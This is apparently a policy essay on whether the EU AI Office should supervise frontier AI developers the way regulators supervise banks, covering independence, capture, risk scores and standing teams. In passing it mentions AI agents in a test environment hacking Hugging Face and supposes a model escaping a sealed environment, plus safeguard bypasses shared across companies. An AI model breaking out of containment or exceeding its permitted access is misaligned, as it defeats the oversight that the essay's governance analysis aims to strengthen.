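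Virkkunen answered doubts about expertise by saying that most of the safety unit has a technical background. The European Commission states that the AI Office has established "the structures and competencies needed" to use its powers. The Office's strength in cybersecurity suits the incidents of 2026 well but helps less with biological weapons or large-scale manipulation, where it probably depends more on contractors and the panel. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times report from late September which found that the know-how for enforcement was still being built. The same newsletter quotes Voss, a political ally of the Commission's president, as saying that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

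Banking also has new problems. The ECB acknowledges that banks find cyberattacks and climate risks increasingly hard to manage, and that its own resources are limited. It is automating routine work to free up supervisors. The AI Office could likewise use AI models to search hundreds of pages of test results for inconsistencies, though it would need to be careful about using a company's model to check that company's report.

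More expertise wouldn't settle everything. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors understood interest rate risk perfectly well and still hesitated.

### Independence

The EU treaties forbid the ECB to take instructions from governments or from other EU institutions. Changing this would require every member state to agree. A finance minister who thinks the ECB is too hard on a national bank can complain in public but can't order the ECB to relent. The ECB still has to explain itself to the European Parliament, and the European Court of Auditors examines its work.

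Banks can also influence supervisors by hiring them. A recent amendment to the Capital Requirements Directive therefore makes supervisors wait before they take certain jobs in the industry, and in April 2026 the EBA issued guidelines on supervisors' independence. Under a broadly similar rule, Commission officials must report a new job in the first two years after leaving, and the Commission can forbid it. But a long wait may deter engineers who expect to return to an AI company from joining the AI Office.

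The treaties protect the Commission from national governments too, by barring commissioners from taking instructions from them. But they don't separate the supervision of AI from the Commission's other aims. The Commission wants more investment in European AI, and it negotiates trade with the United States, where most leading providers are based and whose government opposes international regulation of AI. According to the New York Times report that Uuk summarises, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners hadn't yet decided whether to step up regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm.

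The same conflict exists inside the AI Office. The Office convened a forum of European developers, investors and researchers on how Europe can build its own frontier AI, and the European Commission has tasked it with ranking the forum's recommendations and helping to carry them out. An official in one unit may be trying to help a European developer catch up while a colleague in another decides whether that developer's safety tests were good enough. American companies might suspect the Office of favouring European developers, and safety groups might suspect that it will be too lenient with all developers.

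Neither suspicion is proof of bias. The Commission has long enforced competition law against powerful American companies while negotiating trade with their government. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, days after press reports that worries about trade talks had delayed the decision. So the Commission can impose a large fine under pressure, though perhaps later than it otherwise would. A delay of a few weeks matters little in a competition case that has run for years, but it matters more if the Office wants stronger safeguards on a model that customers are already using.

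Virkkunen's figures and the Commission's statement about structures and competencies answer the charge that the Office lacks capacity, but they don't address its independence. The Office could partly remedy this without a treaty change by publishing its technical findings on a model, except anything dangerous or commercially secret, before the commissioners decide how to respond. The commissioners could still put trade first, but they would have to do so with the findings already public.

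## Should AI developers be supervised as banks are?

In January 2024 Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, warned that AI could "change the course of history" and urged governments to work together on it, Fortune (2024) reported. He proposed financial regulation as a blueprint. Verdict collected replies, some of them sceptical. One analyst said that financial regulators mainly protect the financial system from shocks, which is a different task from keeping a useful technology safe. Another commentator pointed out that people already run AI models on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. No supervisor could follow all those users, but the main proposals for supervision cover only the handful of companies that develop the most capable models.

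In *Streamlining financial regulation while safeguarding stability and tackling new risks*, Hernández de Cos (2026) credits the reforms after the 2008 crisis with making banks markedly more resilient. He helped to oversee those reforms, so he is hardly a neutral judge. The reforms also made banks hold more capital, so they don't show how well supervision would work for companies that have no equivalent of capital.

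### Information and discretion

Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* defines supervision as the power to obtain a company's private information, combined with discretion over what to do about it. Under ordinary regulation, officials check a company against written rules and investigate when they suspect a breach. A supervisor can read internal documents, sit in on meetings and question staff without suspecting a breach, and can respond with anything from informal advice to delaying a launch.

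Wills thinks supervision suits fields in which regulators are uncertain. Suppose a law requires a model to pass a particular biology test before release. If a new tool makes the test meaningless, companies can keep passing it until the legislature amends the law, whereas a supervisor could ask for a better test the same week. Supervision also lets a government learn about risks that are still speculative without restricting companies much.

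Under this plan, the law would require companies to submit to supervision before training a model above some compute threshold. At first, supervisors would mostly collect reports and share good safety practices among developers. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. They would also see the models that companies use only in-house. The AI Act has some of these elements but does not require a licence.

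*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the paper behind Wills's post, argues that governments should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim is important enough to justify the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it.

The case for supervising AI developers is fairly good on the first two conditions. Fixed rules go out of date quickly, and the threat of lawsuits is a weak deterrent against a catastrophe that would cost more than any company could pay. It is much less certain whether supervision could achieve the aim. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had plenty of information and discretion but acted too late, and they understood banking better than anyone yet understands frontier AI.

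### Standing teams

In an essay on the forum LessWrong, Bennett argues for a more intensive version called dedicated continuous supervision, in which a team concentrates on one company and doesn't wait for an annual report. The team reads frequent reports, meets managers regularly and sometimes examines one subject in depth. It need not work in the company's offices. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff assigned to each of the eight largest US banking groups.

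This kind of supervision is expensive, and Bennett finds the full version only in finance and nuclear power. Firms in both industries are complex, their safety can deteriorate quickly, accidents do great damage, and there are few enough large firms for a government to afford a team for each. Bennett thinks all of this applies to AI and counts only three to six US companies at the frontier. The risk of quick deterioration is probably the best of these reasons. Companies concentrate their safety tests around a model's release, but some of the worst risks arise earlier, when a company uses a new model for its own research.

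Bennett acknowledges that finance and nuclear power may have standing supervisory teams for political reasons, because voters remember dramatic accidents and demand inspectors. So the comparison shows which industries get this kind of supervision, but not that it works. The number of companies may also grow as dangerous capabilities become cheaper to reproduce, and governments would then have to reserve full teams for the top tier.

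In August 2026, the American advocacy group ARI published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for US federal law. It proposes a team modelled on the Federal Reserve's to examine each developer's safety practices, while other officials test the models. Doing both makes sense because each can catch what the other misses. For example, examiners can find that a company never ran the tests it promised, while testing can show that a model has become dangerous.

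### Dangers that companies share

A supervisor who examines AI companies one at a time may find each one sound and still miss a risk they share. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, compares this to banking before 2008, when regulators paid too little attention to risks building up across many banks at once. In AI, for example, a method of bypassing one company's safeguards may also work on similar models at other companies before those companies have time to respond.

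Mehta proposes an early-warning system for models that companies use internally. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous findings to a public coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to a group of specialists with a prepared response, such as cutting off a model's network access. It would also look for patterns that no single company can see, such as several companies crossing a danger threshold at about the same time.

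The second part of the system uses three measures to decide how strict a company's controls should be:

- **Effective Compute-at-Risk:** the model's training compute, adjusted for better methods, multiplied by its autonomy and its reach. Autonomy and reach are numbers from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and the most widely used models in the industry.
- **Cumulative Red-Team Hours:** the hours that experts have spent attacking the model, with more weight for independent testers and for those with deeper access.
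- **Alignment Robustness Score:** a number from 0 to 1 for how consistently the model behaves safely under attack or in unfamiliar situations.

If all the testers are fully independent, 1,000 hours of testing through ordinary outside access count as 200 under Mehta's provisional weights, while 300 hours with full access to the model's parameters count as 300. This correction is sensible because a company could otherwise report many hours of testing by people who had very little access to the model.

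A model that scores badly needs larger "buffers", by which Mehta means controls such as stronger isolation, slower deployment and more audits. These controls would tighten across the industry when capabilities advanced quickly and relax when progress slowed. Like the Code's safety margins, they absorb no losses because they are not reserves.

The compute measure is too low if a model's reach is underestimated. A model with 10^27 operations of effective compute, an autonomy of 0.9 and a reach of 0.01 because it runs in a sealed test environment has a score of 9 × 10^24. If it escapes and its reach turns out to be 0.5, the score should have been 50 times higher. To address this, Mehta sets a small minimum for the reach of capable models. But OpenAI's agents were in a test environment before they hacked Hugging Face, which suggests that the minimum shouldn't be very small.

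Mehta also lists several ways in which AI differs from banking. Auditors can't add up a model's capabilities as they add up a balance sheet. No market continuously prices a developer's risk. AI advances within weeks or months, which leaves supervisors less time to think, and no central bank can step in after a failure. A critic could say that the system would therefore only appear as rigorous as bank supervision and would give false assurance. Mehta replies that the system shares only the purpose of the bank rules, and that a pilot would test the measures before anyone relied on them.

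That is a fair defence of a pilot, but it would be weaker once a law attached consequences to the scores, because companies would then try to improve their scores without reducing the risk. Banks did this with their internal models, which is why regulators introduced the output floor. Early warning is the more promising half of the proposal, since it doesn't depend on the three measures. The AI Office could start by looking for patterns in the incident reports it already receives.

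### The company or the model?

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models. Its sample text covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing advanced general-purpose AI. The paper leaves open what such a company would have to do.

One reason to supervise the developer rather than each model is that training compute is a poor guide to a model's danger. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before it answers. It beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly used less compute than the thresholds then under discussion in the US. Compute is also hard to count. Lawmakers have to decide whether to include work repeated when a failed training run restarts from an earlier point, and whether to include the compute another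 model used to produce training data. A company's spending is easier to define and changes less abruptly.

The other reason is that some dangers don't come from any one model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, an employee might sabotage the company's security, or managers might quietly abolish a safety committee. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than drug manufacturing, because attackers keep finding new weaknesses and a widely used model needs constant monitoring. A pill that has left the factory doesn't normally become more dangerous if the manufacturer gets careless, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky.

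A company could try to escape the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious because there are so few developers. They admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous models from smaller companies become common. A company that spent $300 million and copied the leaders' methods would fall outside their rule, even if its model was dangerous.

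The EU already mixes regulation by model with regulation by company. A model's compute brings its provider under the heavier duties, but the Framework covers the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such a mixture a sensible intermediate step. The EU would probably gain little by replacing its compute threshold with a spending threshold. It would gain more by requiring the kind of company-wide risk assessment that banks make.

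### Capture and discretion

Supervisors may come to favour the companies they oversee, because they hope for a job there or absorb the companies' outlook through daily contact. Bennett answers most criticisms of supervision by saying that other kinds of regulation have the same problems, but accepts that supervision makes this one worse because supervisors have a lot of discretion and work largely in secret.

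Some of Wills's remedies, such as rotating supervisors and making them wait before they join the industry, are already part of European bank supervision. Wills would also assign someone to argue against the team's view, and would divide supervision among several agencies because a company would find it harder to win over all of them. The EU can't divide supervision of general-purpose models this way under present law, because Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise them.

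The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 partly guards against conflicts of interest among the outside experts the Commission hires. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months, but such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify the expert. An automatic ban would be simpler, but it might leave the Commission with hardly anyone qualified to test a frontier model.

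Mehta worries that a government could abuse its access by using safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities or to punish a developer that has fallen out of political favour. Mehta would limit by law what officials may do with the reports and make the whole system expire unless legislators renew it. ARI's plan would also expire after nine years unless Congress voted to renew it.

Discretion can also lead to arbitrary decisions, and companies may not know in advance what will satisfy a supervisor. The usual answer is to give them a hearing and a right of appeal. But every such protection takes time, and bank supervisors have mostly gone wrong by acting too late. (That record may be somewhat one-sided, since a failed bank leads to a public inquiry and a needlessly delayed product usually doesn't.)

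ARI's emergency procedure is a good compromise. Senior officials could stop a dangerous activity at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. Officials could therefore act before they had a complete case, and the company wouldn't have to wait long for a judge. The Commission can also act quickly through interim measures, but it must first find an apparent breach of the Act, which could be difficult with a new kind of danger.

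### Scope, leaks and missing measures

Legislators tend to give an existing supervisor more work. Wills wants a clear legal focus on the most serious risks, and Bennett wants separate regulators for other concerns, such as privacy and discrimination. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, has already extended the AI Office's supervision to many AI systems and made the Commission responsible for checking some of them before they go on the market.

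The Omnibus also introduces a deadline. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on one of these systems, the Office should say within four months whether it will and, if not, why. No similar deadline applies to a Model Report. A busy office will naturally deal first with work that has a deadline, even if an unread report on a frontier model is more important.

Leaks are another danger, because a supervisor that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target for spies. Bennett proposes that the supervisor examine a model's inner workings at the company's offices without taking a copy away. The company could watch the tests there, but the Commission can make it switch off its logs. The Commission must also check outside experts' security arrangements before appointing them.

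The hardest objection to bank-style supervision is that there are no agreed measures of AI risk. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a reactor core is likely to suffer damage, and banks can estimate their losses in a bad year. Bennett acknowledges that AI lacks such measures but thinks this strengthens the case for flexible supervision, because good fixed rules would require them too.

Bennett is right about the rules, but even supervisors with discretion need ways to measure risk. An official who can't show that a risk has grown will struggle to justify delaying a product worth billions, and the company will struggle to prove the official wrong.

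Supervisors can still judge how a company manages its risks, for instance whether it ran the tests it promised. ARI would add minimum federal standards for every developer's safety framework and have government examiners judge whether each framework meets them. Such standards could partly serve the purpose of Pillar 1, because companies couldn't lower them together. But they would mostly set minimum practices, and a company could follow them all and still release a dangerous model.

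### What the AI Office could copy from the banks

Five features of bank supervision look useful for AI, and the Commission could introduce most of them in some form without new legislation.

| Feature | Under present law | What would need an amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Annual decision letter | Possible as a non-binding letter | A duty to send it, and general power to give orders in it |
| Score | Possible as an internal tool | Automatic consequences for a bad score |
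| Comparison across companies | Possible | Regular reports in a fixed format from every provider |
| Standing team | Possible with the available staff | Power to enter offices and question staff about models |
| Annual fee | Not possible | The fee itself |

#### An annual letter

Article 89, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the AI Office take "the necessary actions" to monitor compliance. That seems broad enough for the Office to send each provider a yearly letter listing the documents it has read, the weaknesses it found and what it wants to see next year. The Office couldn't use the letter to order a company to widen its safety margin, because the Commission can request such mitigation only after an evaluation has raised serious concern.

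Even so, the letter could have legal weight. The Commission can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach, and a company that had ignored a written warning would find it hard to claim that it had been careful. A company with a favourable letter might cite it in its defence when another official raised a concern, so the Office should state in the letter what it did not examine.

An amendment could make the letter compulsory. The four-month deadline in the Omnibus is a useful precedent because it requires the Office to explain a decision not to act.

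#### A score

The Office could also rate providers from 1 to 4 in areas such as testing, security, governance and incident reporting. The ratings would measure how well a provider manages risk, since nobody can yet reliably measure the risk itself. They would help the Office decide where to focus and show whether a provider was improving.

A score would have less effect on an AI provider than on a bank, because bank supervisors use scores to help decide how much capital a bank must hold. The Commission couldn't fine a provider or restrict its model merely because of a poor score. Publishing the scores might put pressure on providers, but it would also raise questions of confidentiality. Even an average could reveal a lot about individual providers if there were only five of them.

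#### Comparison across companies

Comparing companies with one another is the easiest feature of bank supervision to adopt and probably the most valuable. The Act requires providers to evaluate their models by methods that reflect the state of the art, so what other companies do is relevant to whether a provider complies. The Office can therefore ask every provider the same questions, using the European Commission's power to request information. It would need to use that power with companies that haven't signed the Code, since they don't automatically send it a Framework.

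The Office would find it harder to justify routinely giving every model the same test, because it needs specific grounds for an evaluation. One ground, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, is to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. If someone published a way around several companies' safeguards, the Office could reasonably use this ground to test whether it works on each of their models. This would also detect some of the shared dangers that concern Mehta.

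The Office couldn't pass one company's secrets to another. But it could probably tell a company that its tier for cyber risk was the most lenient it had seen, without saying which companies' tiers were stricter.

#### A standing team

The Commission could assign a team to each leading developer under existing law, because Article 88 of the AI Act entrusts supervision to the AI Office but leaves the Commission free to organise the work. The difficulty is staffing. At the Federal Reserve's ratio of 15 to 20 people per large bank, supervising five developers would take 75 to 100 people, and supervising 15 would take 225 to 300. The Office's safety unit has about 40.

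Under the Omnibus, the Commission should give the Office adequate resources, including enough permanent technical staff, subject to the EU's budget process. Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act Explorer* has advertised posts for 40 new recruits. The Office could use some of them to put three or four people on each of the few leading developers, and the teams could share specialists in biology or cybersecurity.

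Such a team would still lack a bank supervisor's access to offices and staff. The Omnibus provides for on-site inspections when the Office supervises AI systems, so inspectors might be able to visit OpenAI about ChatGPT. They have no such power for the model that ChatGPT runs on, although some of the same engineers may well work on both. Extending the inspection power to models would take a modest amendment.

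#### Fees

Only a change in the law could make providers pay for their supervision. The Omnibus changed the fees for the scientific panel's experts, but member states pay those fees when they call on the panel.

A supervisor may go easy on the companies whose fees fund it. This is a serious problem when companies can choose who examines them. ARI's plan would eventually let private verifiers do some of the work, so it routes their fees through a fund run by the regulator and limits how much of a verifier's income can come from one developer. The AI Office would need such protections less, because a provider that disliked its conclusions couldn't take its fee to another supervisor.
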